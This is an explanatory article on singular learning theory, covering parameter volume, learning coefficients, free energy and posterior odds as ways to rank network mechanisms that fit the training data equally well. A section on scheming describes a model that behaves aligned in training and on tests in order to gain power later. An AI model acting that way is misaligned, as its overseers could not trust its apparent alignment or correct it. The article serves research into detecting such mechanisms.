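# Parameter volume and learning coefficients as a ranking of mechanisms that fit training data equally well

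## When two mechanisms fit the training data equally well, what is left to choose between them?

Parameter volume is the share of a neural network's possible parameter settings that amount to the same solution. The learning coefficient describes how fast that share shrinks as one demands a closer fit to the data. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many different settings give the same predictions. AI safety researchers are interested in both measures because a network can reach the same training result in more than one way, and these ways can have different consequences afterwards.

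### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. For example, a small network might take two whole numbers from 0 to 6 and predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 7, so the right answer for 5 and 4 is 2. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. It repeats this over a few layers and outputs seven probabilities, one for each possible answer. Any setting of all the weights is a point, w, in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight.

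The loss measures how badly a setting fits the training examples. In its usual form it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer:

L(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct answer and n is the number of examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the seven answers has a loss of log 7, about 1.95. A network that assigns 99% probability to every correct answer has a loss of about 0.01.

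Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent. Each step computes the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In the usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, which makes the path noisy. Apart from extras such as weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, only the loss on the training examples guides the steps.

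### Prior and posterior

Bayesian statistics goes about the same problem differently. Instead of following one point downhill, it keeps a probability distribution over the whole of weight space. The prior, φ(w), is the distribution before any data come in, and for a neural network a natural choice is the random distribution from which training draws its starting weights. The posterior is the distribution after the data have come in. It multiplies the prior at each point by the probability that the network at that point gives to the training answers, and rescales the result so that everything adds up to one:

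posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n · L(w))

We can picture this with a cruder procedure, in which we draw networks at random from the prior and discard those that fit the training data badly. If two mechanisms reach the same loss, the exponential factor is the same for both, and they differ only in parameter volume, which is how often a random draw lands on each mechanism.

The frequencies are extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that a network drawn at random from its initialization distribution has a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of making nearly the same predictions as the trained model. Their method tends to underestimate this probability, but it would still be tiny after any plausible correction. In practice,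 volumes are therefore compared by their exponents.

### Outputs, functions and mechanisms

Two networks with equal training loss can compute different input-output functions, or the same function by different mechanisms. A mechanism is the internal algorithm a network uses to compute its outputs. Suppose the clock network trains on 30 of the 49 possible pairs. The loss depends only on its outputs for those 30 pairs, so two networks with the same outputs there can still give different outputs for the other 19. Even two networks that give the same outputs for all 49 pairs can use different mechanisms. One might store a separate entry for each pair, while the other might apply a single rule of addition to every pair.

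It is easy to train networks that fit the same data but behave differently on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 79 transformers (the network design behind today's language models) to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. In all the training sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb was also the main clause's auxiliary, so a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary produce the same question. Every network did perfectly on such sentences. On sentences like "The dog that can bark will sleep", where the two rules produce different questions, the networks split into two groups, one for each rule. Networks trained on strings of brackets also split, with some counting the brackets and others checking their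 nesting.

Showing that mechanisms differ is harder when the behaviour agrees, because one has to examine the networks' internals. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of a few internal units from a run on one input into a run on another, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the output follow the first input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The counts depend somewhat on the threshold. Five language models that differed only in their random seed all needed two components at 90%, but some needed three at 95%.

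Two mechanisms can also be equally accurate without computing the same function. He and colleagues built an exact case of identical function by hand, using a looped network and a one-way chain whose outputs follow the same probabilities for every input. They proved that no number of trials can tell the two apart if each trial only sets the input and reads the output. Recording from one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

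Training constrains how inputs map to outputs, but it generally doesn't determine how the network computes that mapping. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) draws a parallel with evolution, in which a gene network's wiring can change while its function stays the same.

### Why the difference matters for scheming

The gap between behaviour and mechanism matters most in the dispute over whether advanced AI might scheme. A model might do well in training because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it is scheming, which means that it performs well in training as a means to gain power later, for goals that the training did not intend. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) argues that such models might be expected because a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, but also that the extra reasoning may reduce performance, which counts against them.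 Since a schemer would also act aligned on tests of its motives, the two kinds of model could give the same outputs on every training example and so have the same loss. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues from this kind of possibility that standard testing cannot give assurance of safety. But if the two mechanisms differed in parameter volume, and training tended toward the larger volume, we would have some idea which to expect without having to observe a model scheming.

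### What it means for an algorithm to be simple

When two mechanisms have the same loss, simplicity is the usual candidate for choosing between them, but Carlsmith fairly complains that discussions of scheming often leave the word vague. One meaning is description length, the length of the shortest program, in a language such as Python, that expresses the algorithm the weights implement. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger uses this notion, and Carlsmith calls it "re-writing simplicity". The length depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith is not sure that this dependence is harmless when the differences in length between mechanisms may be small, although theorists often dismiss it because a translator from one language to another adds only a fixed amount.

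Carlsmith's alternative is "parameter simplicity", by which an algorithm is simpler if the network uses fewer of its own parameters to encode it. This measure doesn't require rewriting the algorithm, and it concerns a resource that training has to allocate. Carlsmith finds it plausible that training selects for parameter simplicity, since an algorithm that takes up fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which should improve performance. But the freed parameters help by lowering the loss, so the argument doesn't cover the choice between two complete solutions with the same loss. Carlsmith also leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity.

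Volume and the learning coefficient are candidates for that measure. The weights an algorithm relies on have to stay close to particular values, while the rest can take almost any value without harming the outputs. The more weights an algorithm constrains, the smaller the volume of weight space that implements it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains the learning coefficient, λ, as the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution whose remaining error is half as large. Equivalently, once the tolerated error is small, each halving of it divides the volume by about 2 to the power λ. In the simplest case, where a solution constrains d weights independently and leaves the others free, λ equals d/2. λ is therefore like half a count of the weights in use, but it also gives sensible values when an algorithm constrains weights loosely, or only in combination.

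The two notions of simplicity are related. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) constructed a code for transmitting a model in which a solution with a larger volume gets a shorter message. Volume therefore also corresponds to a description length, but in a language fixed by the network's architecture. The Pythia model above takes about 1.2 billion bits to describe in that language.

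There is even a theorem that ties λ to the length of ordinary programs, though for Turing machines, the idealized computers of theoretical computer science, and not for neural networks. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, let every entry in a machine's instruction table be a probability distribution over symbols, which turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous space with a loss defined on it. If the space allows M states and N symbols, and c is the smallest product of states and symbols with which any machine solves the task, then

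λ ≤ ½ (M + N) · c

A short program therefore puts an upper bound on the learning coefficient λ, but not a lower one, because λ also depends on how the machine uses each state and symbol. One example is a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, in a 30-dimensional space. If every dimension were constrained, λ would be 15. A 14-dimensional family of equally good solutions lowers the upper bound to 8, and rough sampling estimates fell between 3.2 and 8.1.

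Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", which means calling a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. If "simple" means "large in volume", then a random draw from the prior lands more often on simple mechanisms by definition, and this doesn't tell us which of two real mechanisms is larger. To compare them, we have to measure their volumes or infer them from facts about the algorithms, such as how many weights each one constrains.

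The criterion for choosing between them must also depend on the mechanism, not just on the function it computes. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) showed that the space of programs can be shaped differently around two Turing machines that make the same predictions, so that the posterior gives them different probabilities. Murfet and Troiani hypothesize that the same holds for neural networks.

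*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) shows how large the difference can be and how it can vanish. Its example is the same clock arithmetic, with target probabilities below 1. A table with a separate row of seven scores for each of the 49 pairs allows 294 independent small changes to the predictions, six per pair, because adding the same amount to all seven scores in a row leaves the predictions unchanged. A shared rule uses one row of scores for every pair and reads it from a shifted position, so it allows only six changes. The two mechanisms make identical predictions, but their learning coefficients are half of these counts, 147 for the table and 3 for the shared rule.

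But this holds only if the table must remain a table and the rule must remain a rule as their weights change. When Lžičař trained an ordinary network and let all its weights vary, he counted 294 independent changes in each of three runs, and the count was the same for networks with random, untrained weights. In a network that flexible, λ is 147 for every mechanism, so the mechanisms tie. λ can differ between mechanisms when the weights cannot change every prediction independently, as in a language model, which has far more possible inputs than weights.

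Even a clean ranking would order mechanisms by the posterior, and gradient descent does not sample from the posterior. Wang and Murfet rely on a correspondence between gradient descent and the posterior, which they state is a hypothesis, not a theorem. Scherlis and Belrose defend a looser version of it, but think the literal claim, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. We therefore need to find out whether a number computed from weight space can order mechanisms with the same training loss, and whether training, as people actually run it, would favor mechanisms in that order.

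## How do volume and the learning coefficient turn into odds between two solutions?

The weights around any solution vary in how well they fit the data, and the posterior penalizes each setting of the weights according to its loss. The posterior probability of a mechanism therefore depends on how much volume its region of weight space has at each level of loss. Watanabe's theory describes how that volume changes with loss near the minimum.

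### The volume law

Take a solution w* that has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and call L(w) − L(w*) the excess loss at w. V(ε) is the prior volume of the weights in that neighbourhood whose excess loss is at most ε. Here L is the average over the whole distribution that the training examples come from, because an average over a finite sample fluctuates. For small ε, Watanabe's law is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

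with natural logarithms. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is the multiplicity and c is a positive constant. λ is always a positive rational number, and m is a whole number between 1 and the number of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the law to the neighbourhood of one solution, which is what makes the coefficient local. Watanabe's original coefficient covers all of weight space and equals the smallest local value among the best solutions.

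If m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve the remaining excess loss, as described earlier. For a solution with λ = 8.5, each halving takes 8.5 more bits and leaves about 1/362 of the volume.

In the simplest case, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, takes a single weight w with excess loss w² on the interval from −1 to 1. The condition w² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2√ε, so the volume shrinks as ε^(1/2). With d weights and a loss that curves upward in every direction, the low-loss weights fill an ellipsoid whose radii are all proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the loss has this bowl shape at its minimum.

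Neural networks are singular, meaning that they break these conditions, and their λ can be well below d/2. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives Filan the example of a model with ten weights whose excess loss is a sum of eight squares. Two of the weights can take any value without changing the loss, so λ is 4 instead of 5. The drop is much larger when weights matter only in combination. Suppose the excess loss is the product of the squares of 100 weights. Setting any one of them to zero makes the excess loss zero, whatever values the other 99 take. λ is then 1/2, compared with 50 for a regular model of the same size.

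### Five losses on a square

The law is easier to see with two weights, x and y, a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, and a tolerance of ε = 0.0001.

If the excess loss is x² + y², the acceptable weights form a disc of radius 0.01, which fills about 0.008% of the square. If it is x², the weight y can take any value, and the acceptable weights form a strip 0.02 wide that fills 1%. If it is x²y², the product of x and y must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so the acceptable weights form a cross along both axes, with arms that widen toward the centre. The exact share is √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), or about 5.6%.

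| Excess loss | λ | m | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9% |
| x² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |
| x²y⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% |

The strip and the cross have the same λ, but the cross has more than five times the volume, so equal learning coefficients don't imply equal volumes. The difference here comes from the multiplicity. The ratio between the volumes grows slowly as the tolerance shrinks, reaching about 15 at ε = 10⁻¹².

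The cross also shows that the law is only approximate even at a tolerance as small as ε = 0.0001. The leading term, ½ √ε · log(1/ε), gives 4.6% there, while the true share is 5.6%. Halving the tolerance from 0.0001 reduces the share by about 0.41 bits, and this reduction approaches the 0.5 bits given by λ only as ε goes to zero.

When the excess loss is a product of powers, as in x²y⁴, the exponents determine λ and m. Under a uniform prior, a weight raised to the power 2k gives the candidate value 1/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of weights that attain it. For x²y⁴ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

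Most losses aren't products of powers. But if a loss is analytic (equal to its own power series), a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that new coordinates can turn it into such a product near any minimum. These coordinates stretch or squeeze volume, which changes the candidates. If the stretching factor contains a coordinate to the power h, that coordinate's candidate becomes (h + 1)/(2k).

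Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works this out for a small neural network with three weights and excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, where c is now the third weight. Substituting c = ab(bt − 1), with t as the new third coordinate, turns the loss into a²b⁴(t² + 1) and gives a stretching factor of |ab²|. Since t² + 1 is never zero, only a and b matter. The candidate from a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the candidate from b is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. Covering the whole neighbourhood takes three other substitutions, but none gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three weights.

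Finding such coordinates is hard. Mathematicians have exact coefficients for some families of models, including mixture models and deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present what they believe is the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss in two weights. They applied it to networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower λ. For networks of ordinary size, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

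### From volume to free energy

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the prior-weighted likelihood summed over it:

Z = ∫ exp(−n · L(w)) · φ(w) dw

The free energy is F = −log Z, so a region with lower free energy holds more posterior probability. To get from volume to free energy, split the loss at each point into L(w*) and the excess loss, and group the weights by their excess loss:

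Z = exp(−n · L(w*)) · ∫ exp(−nε) dV(ε)

If m = 1, then V(ε) = c · ε^λ, and the remaining integral has a closed form:

∫ exp(−nε) · c · λ · ε^(λ−1) dε = c · Γ(λ + 1) · n^(−λ)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Apart from the gamma factor, the result is V(1/n), the volume at a tolerance of 1/n. That makes sense, because the exponential suppresses weights whose excess loss is much more than 1/n. More data therefore has the same effect as a stricter tolerance. If m is larger than 1, the result gains a factor of (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm of Z gives the local free energy:

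F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n + constant

The constant is −log(c · Γ(λ + 1)).

This derivation treats the training loss as if it were the average loss over the whole data distribution. Watanabe's theorem applies to real samples. It uses the training loss in the first term and replaces the constant with a random quantity whose distribution converges as n grows, so the terms in n, log n and log log n keep their form. For a regular model with d parameters, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models.

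### The odds between two solutions

Let A and B be two solutions in separate regions of the same weight space. The logarithm of the posterior odds of A against B is the free energy of B minus the free energy of A. Keeping the two largest terms gives

log odds ≈ n · ΔL + Δλ · log n

where ΔL is the loss of B minus the loss of A, and Δλ is the learning coefficient of B minus that of A. Positive values favour A.

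If the losses are equal, the first term disappears and the odds are n to the power Δλ. Suppose B's coefficient is 1.5 higher than A's, as it would be if B constrained three more weights. With n = 1,000 examples, the log odds in favor of A are 1.5 × ln 1,000 ≈ 10.4, which is about 31,600 to 1. With 100 examples the odds are 1,000 to 1, and with a million they are a billion to 1. At equal loss, the solution with the lower λ has nearly all the posterior probability once there is enough data, however small the difference in λ. Watanabe's followers call this internal model selection because it resembles statisticians' selection between separate models, but occurs between solutions inside one network.

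A small difference in loss can offset a difference in learning coefficient. In the example with 1,000 examples, B would have even odds if its loss were lower by only 0.0104 per example. The effect of a loss gap grows with n, while the effect of a coefficient gap grows only with log n, so more data favors the solution with the lower loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes this as an evolving trade-off, in which a simpler solution with a higher loss can hold most of the posterior at small n and lose it as n grows. At the dataset sizes of large language models, even a very small loss gap can outweigh a sizeable coefficient gap.

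If we average the predictions of all weights, weighted by their posterior probability, the expected excess loss on new examples from the same distribution is about λ/n, so a lower learning coefficient also means better predictions. But Levine points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the selected solution does what its designers intended. A shortcut that works on the training distribution and fails elsewhere could have a lower λ than the intended solution.

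### Why flatness is a poor substitute

Before learning coefficients came into use, researchers often measured the size of a low-loss region by how flat the loss is at its minimum. They used the Hessian, H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a regular model this is sound. The constant c is inversely proportional to the square root of the Hessian's determinant, and the free energy is

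F ≈ n · L(w*) + (d/2) · log n + ½ · log det H + constant

In a singular model the Hessian typically has directions of zero curvature, which make its determinant zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula would assign the region an infinite volume. Lau and colleagues therefore call this measure of flatness ill-defined for neural networks.

Even the remaining curvature can be arbitrary. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and is trained to return the input unchanged. With suitably scaled inputs, the excess loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function and lie on the same curve of equally good solutions. The curvature across that curve is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second, although λ is 1/2 at both. Larger networks often have the same freedom. In a network with ReLU units,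 which replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying all the weights into a unit by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged.

A smooth and smoothly reversible change of coordinates leaves the learning coefficient the same because the coefficient is an exponent. Near w*, such a change stretches volume by a factor that lies between two positive constants, so the new V(ε) lies between two fixed multiples of the old one at every tolerance. This can change c but not λ or m. The volume at a fixed tolerance does depend on the coordinates, unless one converts the prior density along with the weights.

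One might try to rescue flatness by counting the directions with nonzero curvature and ignoring the rest. Half of that count does equal λ if the other directions are exactly free, as with Murfet's eight squares. It fails for x²y⁴ and x⁴ + y⁴, whose second derivatives at the centre of the square are all zero. The count gives zero for both, though their coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2 and one region is about twenty times as large as the other. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, makes a similar objection. A count of zero would mean that the weights have no effect on the loss, when they plainly do. (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the algebraic geometers' name for λ.)

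The learning coefficient does depend on the architecture, however, and on the data distribution. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1, whose output is

w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a very simple function, such as one that returns its input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the best weight is w = 1 and λ is 1/2. If they come from f₂, the best weight is w = 0, where the excess loss grows only as w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16, so the random table is simpler by this measure. If the training data could not distinguish between the two, and the loss still rose in these ways around each one, the odds at n = 1,000 would be about 20 to 1 for the table, ignoring constants. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, since the weights of a real network define an algorithm rather than just blend two ready-made functions. But it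 shows that a low λ means a function is easy for this network to specify, and whether that agrees with other notions of simplicity has to be checked for each kind of network.

### What the formula leaves out

The odds formula drops the multiplicity and the constants, but the multiplicity matters little. If one solution has excess loss x² and another has x²y², both have the same λ, and the odds favor x²y² by 5.6 to 1 at n = 10,000 and 7.9 to 1 at n = 1,000,000. Over the same range, a gap of 1/2 in λ would multiply the odds by ten.

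The constants can matter much more, because they can reverse the order of two solutions over a long range of n. Compare the bowl x² + y², which has λ = 1, with a very narrow trough, 1,000,000x², which has λ = 1/2. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the bowl fills 0.008% of the square and the trough only 0.001%. If the two were rival solutions with equal loss, the bowl would hold more of the posterior up to about 785,000 examples, after which the trough would hold more because of its lower λ. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls this kind of change a "Type-B" transition. The two solutions have the same minimum loss, and the posterior shifts to the less complex one even though its lower-order terms are worse.

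Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, indicate the size of the effect in a trained network. Their network compresses six inputs into two numbers, and its solutions arrange the weights as regular polygons. The pentagon has λ = 7 and the hexagon has λ = 8.5, but the hexagon also has a lower loss, so it becomes the more probable solution once there are enough data. They write that the constants are not well understood, and they assume that the prior contributes most. Their bell-shaped prior makes large weights less probable, which favours the pentagon by a factor of about 16. The formula puts the changeover at 601 examples with this factor and about 445 without it. For another pair of solutions, they calculated 380 examples with the constants and 327 without.

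These shifts are modest, but the network has only 18 weights, and the constants can grow with the size of the network. If two solutions each constrain 100 weights independently, and the first allows each weight twice as much leeway, both have λ = 50, but the first has 2¹⁰⁰ times the volume at every small tolerance. This adds 69 to the log odds in its favor. To offset that, the second solution would need a coefficient lower by 10 at n = 1,000, and still lower by 2.5 at a trillion examples. Comparing coefficients alone is safe only if Δλ · log n is clearly larger than any plausible difference in the constants.

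The formula also may not apply at all. It describes the limit of large n, and Chen and colleagues concede that theory alone may not settle whether it holds at a given finite n. The theorem assumes independent examples, but successive words in a text depend on each other. It also assumes an analytic loss, but the loss of a ReLU network can have kinks. In the polygon network, for example, the loss isn't analytic at the solutions with four corners. Finally, the theorem requires that the excess loss not vary too much between examples relative to its average. This condition holds automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, as in experiments where another network generates the labels. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

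## Why does a mechanism that leaves weights unconstrained occupy more of weight space?

A single hidden unit is enough to show how much volume a mechanism gains by leaving weights free.

### A used unit and an idle one

Suppose a unit multiplies its input x by a weight w, applies tanh (an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1), and multiplies the result by a second weight a, so its output is a·tanh(wx). If the task requires the output tanh(x), the weights can be a = w = 1 or a = w = −1. Changing a stretches the curve vertically and changing w stretches it horizontally, so a change in one weight can't cancel a change in the other. The excess loss therefore rises quadratically in every direction around each solution, and λ = 1.

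Now suppose the rest of the network computes the whole function, so this unit has to output zero. Any weights with a·w = 0 achieve this. Near a = w = 0 the output is roughly a·w·x, so the excess loss is proportional to a²w². This is the cross from the previous section, with λ = 1/2. If two mechanisms have equal loss and only one can leave this unit idle, the odds shift toward that one by a factor of about √n, or 100 at n = 10,000, ignoring the multiplicity and constant factors.

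Several idle units together cost less than the sum of their separate costs. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, works through a network of four tanh units that has to learn tanh(x). The used unit contributes 1 to λ, and the three idle units contribute 5/6 between them, not 3/2. The saving arises because idle units can cancel one another. Their combined output is

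(Σ aᵢwᵢ) · x − ⅓ (Σ aᵢwᵢ³) · x³ + …

If the first sum is zero, the remaining terms involve higher powers of small weights and are tiny. Kurumadani gives a rule for how much the idle units contribute to λ. For one input and one output, the rule divides the idle units into groups of 1, 3, 5 and so on, matching the powers in the expansion. The contribution is half the number of groups filled, counting fractions. Three idle units fill the first group and two-thirds of the second. A hundred idle units fill ten groups and contribute 5, whereas a hundred used units contribute 100. In general the rule gives only an upper bound, but for tanh units with one input it agrees with exact values from earlier work.

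A spare unit can add even less to λ if it copies a used one. When two units have nearly the same incoming weight, the network depends mainly on the sum of their outgoing weights. The remaining excess loss has the form x²y⁴, so the copy adds 1/4 to λ. In the network with three spare units, copying lowers the total λ from 11/6 to 5/3.

Grohs and Trödler (2026) proved in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* that idle units and copies are also the only sources of first-order freedom in ordinary tanh networks of any depth and width. A small change to the weights can leave all outputs the same to first order exactly when a hidden unit has no incoming or no outgoing connection, or when two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. If neither holds, and the data cover enough different inputs, λ at an exact fit is half the number of weights, whatever the mechanism.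 ReLU networks always have some freedom, because each hidden unit allows the rescaling described earlier.

Two mechanisms that both use every tanh unit have the same learning coefficient λ, even if one uses them only very weakly. Telling them apart requires a measure of how much each weight matters.

### What each training example constrains

Counting training examples is another way to estimate this freedom. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) considers a network with N weights and a single output that fits k training examples perfectly. Fitting one example confines the weights to a surface with one dimension fewer than weight space. Each further example removes at most one more dimension, so the weights can usually still move in at least N − k dimensions. They can move in more if some examples repeat constraints that others already impose.

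To find such repeats, compute for each example the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, and make these gradients the columns of a matrix G. The rank of G is the number of independent gradients, and so the number of independent constraints to first order. It also determines the curvature. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, its second derivatives contain the products of these gradients, plus terms multiplied by the errors. At a perfect fit the errors are zero, which leaves

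H = 2GGᵀ

The Hessian H therefore has the same rank as G. The two ranks can differ at a minimum where some error remains, a point that came up in Hebbar's exchange with a commenter. λ is at least half the rank of H and at most (N − d)/2, where d is the dimension of the solution surface.

Hebbar argues that low rank usually comes from discarding information. If the early layers turn several inputs into the same internal values, the gradients for those inputs agree in every later weight and can differ only in the earlier ones. With p earlier weights, these inputs impose at most p + 1 independent constraints, no matter how many inputs there are.

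ReLU units can discard even more. Consider a network with four weights, u, t, v and b:

f(x) = v · ReLU(ux − t) + b

Suppose ten of twelve training examples leave the ReLU off. For those ten, only b affects the output, so they impose one constraint. The other two examples fix the slope and the height of the sloping part. The twelve examples thus impose three constraints on four weights, so λ = 3/2. The remaining freedom is the usual rescaling. Adding another thousand examples on the flat part would not change λ.

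A commenter doubted that low rank always indicates information loss, and the copied tanh unit supports that doubt. With enough examples, the copy lowers the rank below N without discarding any information about the input. When there are more examples than weights, as in most language-model training, the rank is still informative but N − k is not.

In Hebbar's own early experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and 4 examples, neither the dimension of the solution surface nor the complexity of the circuit was a good predictor of which solution training would find. Training found reduced-rank solutions less often in networks with more spare weights. Hebbar guessed that this was because solutions that were less flat had become more numerous, and named the number of separate solution surfaces as the most important factor the argument leaves out.

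A layer of 100 tanh units shows how large that factor can be. If a mechanism uses five distinct units, they can be in any positions, and each can have the signs of its weights flipped. Using a sixth unit multiplies the number of arrangements by 95 × 2 = 190. It also raises λ by almost 1, which shrinks the volume of each arrangement by a factor of nearly n. Ignoring other constants, the extra arrangements therefore outweigh the extra constraints only up to a few hundred examples. With four examples, as in Hebbar's tests, the number of arrangements can easily decide the outcome.

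### Steep and shallow directions

Rank counts every constraint equally. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, objected in a comment on Hebbar's post that a curved direction can be extremely steep or almost as wide as the prior allows, which could change the volume enormously. In Bushnaq's refinement, the broadness of a solution depends on both the number and the size of its independent features.

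Here, a weight's feature is the function of the input that a small change in the weight adds to the output. The simplest case is f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x), where the features are φ₁ and φ₂. Each entry of the Hessian is then twice the average product of two features over the data. If φ₁ and φ₂ are orthogonal, meaning their average product is zero, each weight has its own curvature, equal to twice the mean square of its feature. If a feature's values are a tenth as large, its weight can move ten times as far for the same increase in loss.

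Overlap between features also enlarges the low-loss region, because a change in one weight can partly offset a change in the other. If two features of equal size have a correlation of 0.99, the region is about seven times as large as it would be with no correlation. At a correlation of exactly 1 they are the same feature, so one direction becomes free and λ falls from 1 to 1/2. In this setting the number of independent features determines λ, while their size and overlap affect the constant c in the volume law.

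A feature's mean square also depends on how often it is active. If a circuit runs on one example in 10,000, its weights have about 100 times the leeway they would have if it ran on every example. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method for finding this kind of partial freedom, in the form of directions in weight space that a network needs on some inputs but not on others. The learning coefficient counts a direction as free only if it is free over the whole data distribution. A rarely used circuit therefore adds as much to λ as a constantly used one, although it reduces the volume less at any given tolerance.

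Free directions usually extend forever, so the literal volume of a solution surface is infinite. Hebbar accepts this objection and suggests weighting the volume by the initialization distribution. Parameter volume here means that weighted volume. Penalizing large weights also avoids the infinite volume, but it changes the loss and can shrink a whole surface of solutions to a point.

With a bell-shaped prior, the effect of each direction has a simple formula. Suppose the prior has standard deviation σ and is centred on the solution, and the excess loss in some direction has curvature h. That direction adds

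½ log(1 + nσ²h)

to the free energy. A free direction has h = 0 and adds nothing. With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, a direction with curvature 0.0001 adds 0.35, one with curvature 0.01 adds 2.3, and one with curvature 1 adds 4.6.

A mechanism that constrains more weights can therefore occupy about as much volume as one that constrains fewer, if its constraints are shallower. Suppose one mechanism constrains 500 weights with curvature 1 and another constrains 1,000 weights with curvature 0.01. At n = 10,000, their log-volume penalties are 2,303 and 2,308, nearly equal even though their learning coefficients are 250 and 500. At a million examples, the penalties are 3,454 and 4,605, much lower for the mechanism with fewer constraints. The penalty is also larger for solutions farther from the centre of the prior.

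### Free directions in larger networks

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace free directions to three kinds of internal structure.

Dependence among activations is the most straightforward source of unconstrained weights. If one unit's activation always equals the sum of two others, shifting outgoing weight among the three can leave everything downstream unchanged. With 50 units in the next layer, this gives 50 free directions and lowers the learning coefficient λ by 25. Directions also become free when the network's outputs respond to only a few combinations of the units in a layer, but these are guaranteed to be free only to second order, and higher-order terms in the loss may still constrain them.

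The third kind of free direction comes from ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same examples. The network is linear within such a group, so mixing the units and undoing the mixing in the next layer leaves its output on those examples unchanged. Ten units that switch together have 100 free directions if their incoming weights are independent, while ten units with different switching patterns have only their ten rescalings. The 90 extra directions lower λ by 45. A mechanism's volume therefore depends on how many different switching patterns its units need, and passing values along unchanged reduces the volume very little.

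In real networks such dependence is never exact. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure how fast the volume changes at a chosen nonzero loss tolerance. Their example is a single weight w with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. For c = 0.1, the exponent is about 1/4 at tolerances well above 0.0001, where the fourth-power term dominates, and 1/2 at tolerances well below it, where the squared term dominates. By this measure, a unit that is only slightly used counts as idle until the tolerance is small enough for its contribution to matter. They regard the choice of tolerance as an open problem.

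### What curvature misses

Hessian-based methods stop at second order, so they fail for the idle tanh unit's a²w² term, as they did for x²y⁴ earlier. The formula with h gives the unit a contribution of zero, even though a and w can't both move freely at once. The prior makes the volume finite, but calculating how much of the prior the region covers still requires the higher-order terms.

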